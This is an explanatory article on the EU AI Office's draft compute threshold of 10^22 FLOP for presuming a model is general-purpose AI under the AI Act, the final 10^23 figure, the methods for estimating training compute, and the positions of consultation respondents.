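# The EU AI Office's draft threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose AI models, and its change to 10^23

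## What does the threshold decide, and why was a number needed?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the models that other companies build such products on, which the Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A company that puts a GPAI model on the EU market takes on legal duties.

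In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images was a GPAI model if its training had used more than 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step by a computer, and 10^22 is ten thousand billion billion. The threshold applies to the total number of operations in training, not the number per second. In July 2025 the Commission issued final guidelines that raised the threshold to 10^23 and somewhat changed the test around it. The purpose of both thresholds is to tell a developer whether Chapter V of the AI Act is likely to apply at all.

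### A definition without a measure

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition covers such models however a company releases them, whether as a free download or a paid service. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before any release.

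Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the AI Act, distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, a chatbot is a system built on the language model that writes its replies.

Developers have to decide whether their own models count as general-purpose, which depends on whether a model competently performs a wide range of tasks. Both competence and range are matters of degree. If a small firm's model summarises articles, translates between three languages and writes passable letters, but fails at arithmetic and programming, lawyers could argue either way about whether it meets the definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued in final form on 18 July, acknowledges that the definition lists general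 factors and gives developers no specific criteria to check a model against.

Recital 98 comes closer to a test. Under it, models with "at least a billion of parameters" that are trained on "a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" should count as general and competent enough. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Self-supervision means that the model learns by predicting missing pieces of raw data, such as the next word in a text, so people don't need to label examples.

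Any developer knows how many parameters its model has, but the recital doesn't specify how much data is "a large amount", as the AI Office pointed out in its consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. Developers usually measure text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. Of two models with a billion parameters each, one might have been trained on ten billion tokens and the other on several trillion. Both meet the recital's figure for size, but the recital doesn't specify where between those two amounts of data the line falls. It also doesn't address models with fewer than a billion parameters, which could in principle still satisfy Article 3(63).

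### Why training compute

The AI Office thought it impossible to list the tasks that would qualify a model, the most direct solution, because such models have so many uses. It also considered benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, but judged them still too immature to support a reliable rule. It wanted a criterion that developers could check easily, because many would have to check it, including small ones that would turn out to have no duties.

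Training compute, the number of FLOP used to train a model, reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data, so the regulator can set one threshold instead of two. For a given type of model, it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, which for text are tokens. A model with one billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about as much compute as one with two billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

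This also indirectly fills the gap in recital 98. For a model with the recital's one billion parameters, choosing a compute figure also sets a quantity of training data. The AI Office chose 10^22 FLOP as its estimate of the compute typically needed to train a model of that size, and the Commission later chose 10^23 as a better estimate. At a fixed model size, the change increases the quantity meant by "a large amount of data" tenfold.

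Because training compute depends on both model size and the amount of training data, a model with half a billion parameters can cross the threshold if its developer trains it on enough text, even though it falls short of the recital's one billion parameters. A much bigger model with little training can stay below. In both documents the Commission's staff call compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and neither version uses the threshold as the only test. Under the final guidelines the model must also be able to generate language, as text or audio, or to generate images or video from text. The choice of outputs reflects recital 99, which gives large generative models as the typical example of a GPAI model. There are still exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a GPAI model if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold still counts as one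 if it proves unusually general.

### What a provider has to do

The duties fall on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It may be a company, an individual or a public authority, inside or outside the EU, and it may charge for the model or give it away. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what the provider must then do:

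- Write technical documentation and keep it up to date, covering the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The AI Office can ask to see it.
- Give information to the firms that build the model into their own systems. They need to know what the model is for, what it can and cannot do, and how to integrate it.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works.
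- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.
- Appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market, if the provider is established elsewhere.

These obligations are mostly paperwork, which can be difficult for a developer that kept poor records of its training data. They don't require anyone to get permission before releasing a model, and they don't require an ordinary GPAI provider to test for dangerous capabilities.

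The classification also affects who supervises the products built on a model. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the GPAI model inside them, with exceptions that include certain systems from law enforcement authorities and financial institutions. If a firm makes both the model and the product, crossing the threshold can therefore mean that the AI Office, not a national authority, supervises the product as well.

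The number also matters to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the European Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the entry threshold, or at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original belongs to the more strictly regulated class of models with systemic risk.

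Providers of open-source models are exempt from some obligations. They do not have to write the technical documentation, supply information to downstream firms or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use, and take no payment for it. The European Commission reads these conditions strictly, so a research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users.

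Providers of open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's parameters reveals a good deal about the model, but not necessarily what data it was trained on or whether its developer respected copyright. The choice between 10^22 and 10^23 therefore still matters to an academic group or a small open-source project, provided that it places its model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.

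### The other threshold, at 10^25 FLOP

The 10^25 FLOP threshold often mentioned in discussions of the AI Act is for GPAI models "with systemic risk", the Act's stricter category for the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a GPAI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold is a hundred times the final 10^23 threshold for counting as a GPAI model, and a thousand times the 10^22 in the draft.

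The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties apply in addition to the ordinary ones, and the open-source exemption no longer applies. The provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or otherwise poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

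To check a model against the entry threshold, developers count only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. The count for the 10^25 threshold is cumulative and also includes, for example, compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible.

The 10^25 threshold also has a different legal basis. It is written into the Act itself, so the Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block by objecting within three months, or six if either extends the period. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reported that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers'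 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models looked set to pass 10^25 within months. The Omnibus of July 2026 changed neither the figure nor the Commission's power to amend it.

The entry threshold appears only in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act. The Commission can amend or withdraw these guidelines without giving Parliament or the Council a veto, which is why the threshold could rise tenfold between April and July 2025.

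### How much weight the guidelines carry

Guidelines of this kind bind neither providers nor courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer whose model used 3 × 10^23 FLOP can argue that it is not general enough to satisfy Article 3(63). If the Commission disagrees, the outcome depends on the article's wording. A model below 10^23 FLOP can also still count as a general-purpose AI model.

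In practice, the number matters more than its legal status suggests. The European Commission says it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, and the Act gives it exclusive power to enforce the GPAI rules, so no national regulator can take a different view of which models count. Until a case reaches the Court, a cautious company will plan around the Commission's reading, though the Commission has also committed to assessing each model case by case.

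### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | The AI Office opens the consultation, proposing 10^22 FLOP |
| 22 May 2025 | The consultation closes |
| 30 June 2025 | The Commission presents an earlier version of the guidelines to the AI Board, where the member states sit |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final guidelines, with 10^23 FLOP |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to providers of newly released GPAI models |
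| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The AI Office had expected to publish the guidelines in May or June 2025, but developers learned the final figure fifteen days before the duties began. The short notice mattered less because, for the first year, the duties were binding but the Commission could not punish a breach. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

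The Omnibus postponed parts of the AI Act, which has caused some confusion about what is in force. It moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. It also gave providers of systems already generating synthetic content until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. These changes concern systems, and the European Parliament and Council did not change the two provisions that set the dates for GPAI models, Articles 113(b) and 111(3). In Chapter V, they rewrote only a paragraph on assessing codes of practice.

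Enforcement of the GPAI rules began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission confirmed two days beforehand that the AI Office would start enforcing them, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported on 3 August that the powers had taken effect. Only the 2027 deadline for older models remains. Their providers do not have to retrain a model to meet it if retraining is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gap in the copyright policy and the training summary.

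## How did the AI Office arrive at 10^22 FLOP?

After choosing training compute as its measure, the AI Office had to estimate how much compute it typically takes to train a one-billion-parameter model. It based the estimate on four existing models, which an annex to the consultation draft describes but does not name.

### Choosing compute over a test of abilities

Four months before the draft, the Commission had given developers little guidance. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, said that a model could be general enough while handling only one modality (a kind of data, such as text or images), if that modality was flexible. It added that further clarification would draw on work by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The centre ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, according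 to a statement by the Joint Research Centre (2025), so the AI Office published its draft while they were still working. Two of the experts' studies, published in October 2025, bear directly on the choice of compute.

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) designed the kind of test that the AI Office had decided against for the time being. They recommend using more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model has rated how much each question demands of abilities such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which the model answers correctly half the time. Averaging benchmark results would be simpler but misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a blind guess is right.

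This supports the AI Office's view that benchmarks were "too immature" to base a rule on. Even with the better method, a regulator would still have to decide which abilities count, how to combine the scores and where to set the cutoff, and developers would have to run the tests. A small firm can work out its training compute from records it should already have.

The scores also suggest that model size is a rough guide to ability. A Llama model with one billion parameters averaged 1.61, below the lowest illustrative cutoff of 3 that Burden and colleagues tried. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, averaged 2.85, higher than the 2.63 of a Llama model with 11 billion parameters.

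Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, considered compute the best proxy available before a model's release. A developer can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can check it without seeing how the model works. But they found that the link between compute and capability had weakened, partly because developers now gain more from techniques applied after the main training run. They recommended using compute thresholds specifically to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The AI Office was instead using compute to separate models that are barely general from those that are not general.

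The AI Office called this imperfect proxy "currently the best metric for legal certainty", a claim more about predictability than accuracy. A developer can find out which side of the threshold its model is on, even if the threshold misclassifies some models. The European Commission also warned in the draft that the figure would probably change as the technology developed.

### Two ways to estimate compute

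The AI Office gave developers two ways to estimate training compute and let them use either. The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For large transformers, the design behind most current language models, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training examples, such as tokens. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

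P includes only the parameters that are active when the model processes a token. This matters for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one built from sixteen 3.8-billion-parameter components, with 6.6 billion active parameters, so its P is 6.6 billion.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

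C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), L is the length of training in seconds, H is the peak number of operations each GPU can perform per second, and U is the share of that peak the developer achieved.

The AI Office applied both methods to its Model A, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The first method gives 6 × 1.1 billion × 3 trillion, or 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP. The second starts from the documented 3,456 GPU hours per 300 billion tokens, or about 35,000 GPU hours (126 million seconds) for the full run. Multiplying by a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 56% gives about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

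The two results are not fully independent, although the European Commission treats the second as confirmation of the first in its draft. Developers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model's design requires by the number the chips could have done at full speed. The 56% utilisation figure therefore already includes an estimate of the first kind, and the agreement mainly shows that the developer's records are consistent. The results differ by about 6%, slightly more than the 5% error that the AI Office was prepared to accept in an approximation, but this does not affect Model A's classification.

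Utilisation is the hardest of the four hardware figures to guess. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, puts the model's total training compute at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, between the draft threshold and the final one. Almost all of it was used in the main training run. During post-training, when developers refine a model's behaviour, utilisation stayed well below 10% because the chips spent much of their time waiting. Anyone who applied Model A's 56% to post-training would overstate the compute used in that stage more than fivefold.

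### The four reference models

Published documentation for four well-known models matches the details in the annex. The AI Office has not confirmed the names, so these identifications are inferences.

Model A appears to be TinyLlama. *TinyLlama* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same number of parameters, tokens and GPU hours. It also lists 4,830 GPU hours for Pythia-1.0B, the figure the annex gives for Model B. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models built to study how language models change with size and during training. Model C matches phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*.

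Model D is probably the image generator Stable Diffusion v2. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours on the same type of chip. This match is a little less certain, because the card gives no parameter count and the heading above that figure still refers to version 1.

| Model | Probable identity | Parameters | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
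| A | TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion tokens, checked against GPU hours | 2 × 10^22 |
| B | Pythia-1.0B | 1 billion | 4,830 GPU hours | 3 × 10^21 |
| C | phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| D | Stable Diffusion v2 | 1 billion | 200,000 GPU hours | 1.2 × 10^23 |

These four estimates are weak evidence for a typical value of 10^22 FLOP. The highest is 40 times the lowest, and three of the four are above 10^22. The AI Office did not explain how it derived 10^22 from them. The estimates' arithmetic mean is about 5.5 × 10^22, and their geometric mean, which is better suited to numbers this far apart, is about 2.7 × 10^22. The geometric mean of A and B alone, the two language models of roughly the right size, is about 8 × 10^21, which rounds to 10^22.

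Model C has almost four times the one billion parameters mentioned in recital 98, so its total training compute is a poor guide to what a one-billion-parameter model would need. Training a one-billion-parameter model on the same 3.3 trillion tokens as Model C would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the same as Model A.

The estimate for Model B is probably too high, because the AI Office had no utilisation figure for it and used Model A's 56%. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens, so the architecture-based formula gives only 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 35%. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues also suggests lower utilisation, since Pythia-1.0B needed 40% more GPU time than TinyLlama for the same number of tokens, although it is slightly smaller. With this correction, the highest estimate is nearly 70 times the lowest.

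The AI Office used the same 56% utilisation for Model D, an image model with a different design. That estimate could also be far off, but Model D would fall below 10^22 FLOP only if utilisation were below 5%.

The typical amount of training data also depended on when and why a developer trained its model. Biderman and colleagues chose 300 billion tokens for one reference model to match earlier models such as GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues believed the other was the first attempt to train a model of about one billion parameters on as many as 3 trillion tokens.

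The 10^22 figure is easier to defend as a lower limit than as an estimate of typical compute. If the AI Office had set the threshold at the typical value, many of the models that recital 98 seems to describe would have fallen below it. Three of the four reference models are above 10^22, and the fourth is a language model trained on much less data than the other two language models.

### What counts as "a large amount of data"

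Under a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, recital 98's "large amount of data" means about 1.7 trillion tokens for a model with exactly one billion parameters. Larger models reach the threshold with fewer tokens. The eight Pythia models illustrate this, since they were all trained on the same amount of text. By the architecture-based formula, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters are above 10^22 FLOP, and the other six, including one with 2.8 billion parameters, are below.

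Training compute depends on how much text a model processes, including repeats. TinyLlama's developers had about 950 billion tokens of distinct text and trained on it roughly three times. A single pass would have taken about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A developer could therefore cross the threshold by training for longer on the same data.

A university group could also reach the threshold. Zhang and colleagues used 16 GPUs for the original TinyLlama. Those GPUs would perform 10^22 operations in about six weeks at the speed and utilisation given in the annex.

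### A presumption in both directions

The draft presumed that a model that could generate text or images was general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, and that it was not if it was trained with less. The presumption was rebuttable, meaning that evidence could overturn it. Models that generated neither text nor images could still qualify if they were comparably general and capable.

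The European Commission's draft illustrates this with six hypothetical models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Presumed to be a GPAI model? | The AI Office's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text from the internet | 10^23 | Yes | Rebuttal unlikely |
| Speech model that matches general text models on benchmarks | 10^23 | No | Should count as a GPAI model |
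| Language model with little training | 10^20 | No | Out of scope |
| Model trained only on code | 10^23 | Yes | Rebuttal possible, since it can only code |
| Model that transcribes speech | 10^23 | Yes | Rebuttal possible, since it can only transcribe |
| Model that sharpens low-resolution images | 10^23 | Yes | Rebuttal possible, since it can only upscale images |

The transcription model is presumed to be general-purpose because it outputs text, and the upscaling model because it outputs an image. Both are plainly narrow, but their developers would have had to rebut the presumption. The AI Office suggested that the modality or other characteristics of the training data could be grounds for doing so, but did not describe a procedure.

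In its 2024 questions and answers, the European Commission had accepted that a model fine-tuned to be particularly good at one task could still be general. There is a stronger case that the coding model in the example is not general, because it was trained only on code.

The speech model shows that the AI Office would still accept benchmarks as evidence in an individual case. Of the six examples, however, even those nearest the threshold use ten times as much compute, so a developer with a model at 9 × 10^21 or 2 × 10^22 FLOP would have learned little from them about how strong the evidence had to be.

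### The threshold for modified models

The AI Office derived a second threshold from the first. It would presume that a company was itself a provider if the company put a modified version of someone else's GPAI model on the market and the modification, such as fine-tuning, used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 3 × 10^21. The Act contains no compute figure for modifications, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* pointed out.

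The AI Office reasoned that a modification this large would significantly change what the model could do, and would probably involve enough new data to matter for copyright. It gave no calculation for choosing one third. The modifier's duties would cover only the modification, so its documentation and training summary would not have to describe the original model's training. The office used the same fraction to decide whether a developer's further work on its own model produced a distinct model, with separate documentation, or a new version of the old one.

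For comparison, the annex estimates that training Model B from scratch takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The AI Office thought few modifications were that large at the time, but expected more to reach the threshold as companies used more compute on them.

The threshold for modifications was a fixed amount of compute, regardless of how much had been used to train the original model. A modification would have to add about a third to the compute of a model that had only just reached 10^22 FLOP, but only 0.3% to that of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Larger models also needed less new data to reach the threshold. By the architecture-based formula, a company would cross it after training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 71 billion more tokens, or a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion.

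## What did respondents say about the number and about measuring compute?

The AI Office put its proposal to a survey that closed on 22 May 2025. The survey treated the choice of compute and the choice of 10^22 FLOP as separate questions, so a respondent could accept one and reject the other. Four questions concerned the entry threshold:

- Is training compute currently the best metric for generality and capabilities, despite its shortcomings?
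- Is 10^22 FLOP a reasonable threshold for presuming that a model is general-purpose?
- How many models and how many entities would that threshold, or the respondent's own alternative, bring within the Act?
- Beyond the draft's examples, where should the guidelines clarify whether a developer can rebut the presumption?

Another question asked whether compute was also the best way to measure how much a company had modified a model.

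### Who replied

The European Commission invited replies from model providers, firms that build on their models, civil society, academics, other independent experts and public authorities. The published positions of five organisations (three trade associations, a research institute and a large developer) give a partial view of the response. Because these organisations chose to publish and include no open-source developer or civil society group, their positions do not show how opinion divided across the whole survey.

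AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), from a trade body for banks and other firms in wholesale financial markets, accepted 10^22 but disagreed that compute is the best metric. FIZ Karlsruhe's *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), from a German institute that provides research and patent information, rejected both the number and compute as the best metric. BSA (2025), which represents the enterprise software industry, called the compute test "an arbitrary threshold" and asked for a qualitative one.

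The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2025) took no position on the number or on how to measure compute. Most of the reply concerns the code of practice, a separate document on how providers can meet their duties. The association did warn, citing DeepSeek's rapid rise, that the small technology firms it represents could not assume they would stay outside the rules.

The fifth document, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025), is unsigned but comes from Microsoft. The German parliament's lobby register, in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists it among the papers filed by Microsoft Deutschland. The company sent it to the German economics ministry on 23 June, a month after the survey closed. The document repeats the survey's first question word for word, which suggests it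 draws on a reply to the Commission.

| Respondent | Is compute the best metric? | Is 10^22 FLOP reasonable? | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFME | No | Yes | Also consider model architecture and range of tasks |
| FIZ Karlsruhe | No | No | A risk assessment, benchmarks or two thresholds |
| BSA | No | Objects to any compute threshold | A qualitative test of core capabilities |
| Microsoft | Only as an interim numerical proxy | No view | An optional test of capabilities |
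| The App Association | No view | No view | Clearer duties for small firms that modify models |

### Objections to the number

None of the five proposed a different figure. AFME thought 10^22 was high enough for now, though it gave no calculation, and worried mainly about whether the threshold would stay high enough.

FIZ Karlsruhe answered "No" to the question about 10^22 and then discussed alternatives to compute. Its only evidence against the number itself was an example in its answer to the previous question, where it argued that capable models were already falling below the threshold. It cited OpenAI's o4-mini, which "is said to have" around 8 billion parameters, and calculated that a model of that size would need at least 4 × 10^11 training tokens to count as general-purpose.

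This example is unconvincing. By the architecture-based formula, an 8-billion-parameter model passes 10^22 FLOP after about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens, roughly half of FIZ's figure. Developers commonly train small models on trillions of tokens. Microsoft trained phi-3-mini, which is less than half that size, on 3.3 trillion. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would have used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, sixteen times the draft threshold. At 8 billion parameters, o4-mini would fall below 10^22 only if OpenAI had trained it on less text than the Pythia models were trained on, and that parameter count is hearsay.

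When asked how many models and entities the threshold would cover, neither AFME nor FIZ gave an estimate that could help the AI Office work out how much paperwork a given threshold would create. FIZ thought a reliable estimate was impossible because fine-tuning is so easy and powerful models are freely available. On Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, a single entry can represent several adapted or compressed variants.

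### When should a developer be able to rebut the presumption?

AFME wanted an exception for regulated, well-defined uses such as credit assessment and compliance. This confuses what a model can do with what a company uses it for. The definition in Article 3(63) depends on the model's abilities, and a general language model is still general when a bank uses it only to check contracts. AFME's argument is stronger for a model trained only for one such task.

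FIZ Karlsruhe suggested excluding models that a company uses purely internally, although internal use affects whether a model has been placed on the market, not how general it is. It also thought the draft was inconsistent, because the AI Office had said that nobody could list the tasks that make a model general, yet it would let a developer avoid the classification by showing that its model performs only a narrow set of tasks. I think the two positions are compatible, because one can recognise that a model's tasks are narrow without listing every task that would make a model general.

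More usefully, FIZ argued that a rebuttal should depend on how hard the model's restriction is to remove. Users can sometimes remove limits built into a language model by training it further, and Hugging Face hosts many models altered in this way. A model trained only on code would need a lot of new training to gain other knowledge, while a general model that merely refuses to discuss anything except code may be much easier to unlock. The draft's examples are all models that are narrow because of their training, so they don't settle how to treat a general model that refuses other topics.

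### Does compute track ability?

Respondents' main objection to the metric was that developers can make a model more capable without adding to its counted compute. FIZ Karlsruhe gave three examples. In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, which performs better than its own training would suggest. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. In few-shot prompting, the user includes worked examples with the question.

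Distillation is the most serious of these, because it changes the model itself. One remedy would be to add some of the large model's compute to the small model's total, but it is hard to decide how much to include. FIZ pointed out that other models wrote much of the text that developers now collect from the internet, and that developers also use models to label their data. If all of that compute counted, nobody could calculate a total. FIZ proposed treating a distilled model as a derivative of the larger one, not as a distinct model. That is easier to apply when the same company made both.

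Microsoft, by contrast, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset and cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep. Excluding this compute makes the total easier to calculate, but the total then reflects less of what makes small models good.

Retrieval and prompting are weaker objections because they improve the product built around a model but leave its parameters unchanged, and the AI Act regulates models and systems separately. But the two are not completely separate. Burden and colleagues argue that regulators should consider such additions when judging generality, since a calculator or web search can let a model do tasks it otherwise could not. They suggest that policymakers fix the set of tools a model may use during assessment. These tools also complicate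 tests of ability, because the same model, with the same training compute, could pass with a search tool and fail without one.

The evidence that compute tracks broad ability is better than these objections imply. Erben and colleagues cite results from 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. Compute also predicts average performance across many tasks, though only weakly once developers refine a model after its main training run. It does not reliably predict performance on any single task, but average performance is more relevant to a definition based on "a wide range of distinct tasks".

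One advantage they list is that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold directs regulation at the best-resourced companies. This advantage largely disappears at the draft threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which a university group could reach with 16 GPUs in six weeks.

Microsoft defended compute mainly by comparing it with other numbers. It argued that the volume of training data is a worse guide to capability, because quality matters more than quantity, and that the amount invested is even less closely related to capability. It also said providers would have to track compute anyway to work out their energy consumption. These arguments support compute only as the best single number, and Microsoft thought direct evaluations of capability were better than any of these numbers.

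### Modifications

Respondents also disagreed about using compute to measure modifications. FIZ Karlsruhe opposed it for the same reasons as before. AFME supported it, despite having rejected compute for classifying models. But elsewhere in its reply, AFME said that downstream users should not become providers on the basis of compute alone, and that the modification should first have to significantly expand the model's tasks or modalities.

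Compute may be a worse guide for modifications than for whole models. Erben and colleagues note that fine-tuning can substantially improve specific abilities with relatively little compute. A modification that uses a lot of compute can also leave the model narrower than before.

BSA said, for example, that a company that adjusts a model to filter emails should not have the same duties as the developer of a large public-facing model. But under the draft, a company adjusting a 7-billion-parameter model would have had to train it on about 71 billion tokens to become a provider, far more than an email filter should need. Even then, its duties would have covered only the modification.

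Even with that limit, The App Association was unsure what its members would have to do. It argued that there is no standard way to separate the effects of a modification from the behaviour of the underlying model, and that a small firm may have no access to the original training data.

### Who can check the figure?

FIZ Karlsruhe found in a sample of published models that developers usually state the number of parameters but less often the number of tokens. One example was the model that topped Hugging Face's leaderboard before the leaderboard closed. AFME said that many providers do not disclose their compute. It suggested that chip makers and cloud companies might have to change their terms of service and supply the data, as they do for carbon emissions.

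This should rarely be a problem for the developer itself, which knows how much text it used or how long it ran its chips. It is harder for a company that modifies someone else's model. Such a company needed to know only the compute for its own modification to tell whether it had passed the draft's fixed limit of 3 × 10^21 FLOP. But to estimate that compute from the model's design, it would need the parameter count, which it may not have if it fine-tunes a closed model through a hosted service.

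The lack of disclosure matters more at 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft objected to a rule in the draft under which a modified model could enter the systemic-risk category if the compute used for the original model and the modification together exceeded that threshold. The modifier might not know how much compute the original model used, because the draft code of practice had providers disclose it only to the authorities. Microsoft also feared that companies just below the threshold would avoid minor safety improvements to stay below it.

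Regulators have to rely on what developers report or find a way to check it. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for estimates made with both the hardware-based and architecture-based methods and looking for discrepancies. Cloud companies hold records that could help, but it is unclear whether the Act lets a regulator demand them. There is also no standard method for measuring compute across different kinds of model. Microsoft asked the AI Office to accept robust estimates in the meantime and to support international work on a standard.

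Developers could also design models to stay just below a threshold, and FIZ expected them to. Erben and colleagues consider compute fairly resistant to this, because using less of it also limits what a model can do, but they accept that any definition gives developers an incentive to comply only on paper. At the entry threshold that incentive is modest, because a company would give up some performance only to avoid documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary.

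### Risk, benchmarks or two thresholds

FIZ Karlsruhe proposed three alternatives. Under the first, providers would decide whether the rules applied by assessing the risks of their models' likely uses, much as companies already judge whether data can identify a person under EU data protection law. FIZ compared this with product safety, which depends on hazards such as sharp edges rather than on how long the plastic spent in the oven. BSA also wanted a risk-based approach.

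Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model by its generality and competence and does not mention risk, so how dangerous a model is does not determine whether it meets the definition. The Act deals with risk separately, through its systemic-risk category and its rules for AI systems. Guidelines can interpret the definition but can't replace it.

FIZ's second proposal was to use a range of established benchmarks. Providers already publish benchmark scores when they release a model, so the industry seems to consider the tests adequate, and running them costs little compared with training. FIZ also thought developers would have little reason to score badly on purpose to avoid regulation, because that would make their products look weak.

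That argument works well for companies that compete on ability, but less well for a small developer near the threshold, which may care more about avoiding the duties than about its ranking. Developers also tune models to score well, as FIZ acknowledged, and this could make a narrow model look general. Microsoft thought benchmarks alone could not yet support legal certainty, because top models quickly reach the maximum score, new tests keep replacing old ones and there is no standard approach. It wanted a capability test as an option alongside compute.

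BSA complained that a compute threshold would need repeated revision, leaving companies, especially small ones, unable to plan their training. But FIZ accepted that a regulator would also have to keep revising benchmarks and minimum scores. Any test in this field would need frequent revision, so that need is a weak reason to choose one test over another.

FIZ's third proposal, if the Commission insisted on using compute, was to set two thresholds. Models below the lower one would not count as general-purpose, models above the upper one would, and the regulator would weigh several factors for those in between. FIZ did not suggest figures. If the thresholds were 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, for example, three of the AI Office's four reference models would fall in between and need an individual assessment. A fixed upper threshold would also classify a sufficiently large speech-transcription model as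 general-purpose, without the chance of rebuttal that the draft allowed.

### How a test of abilities would work

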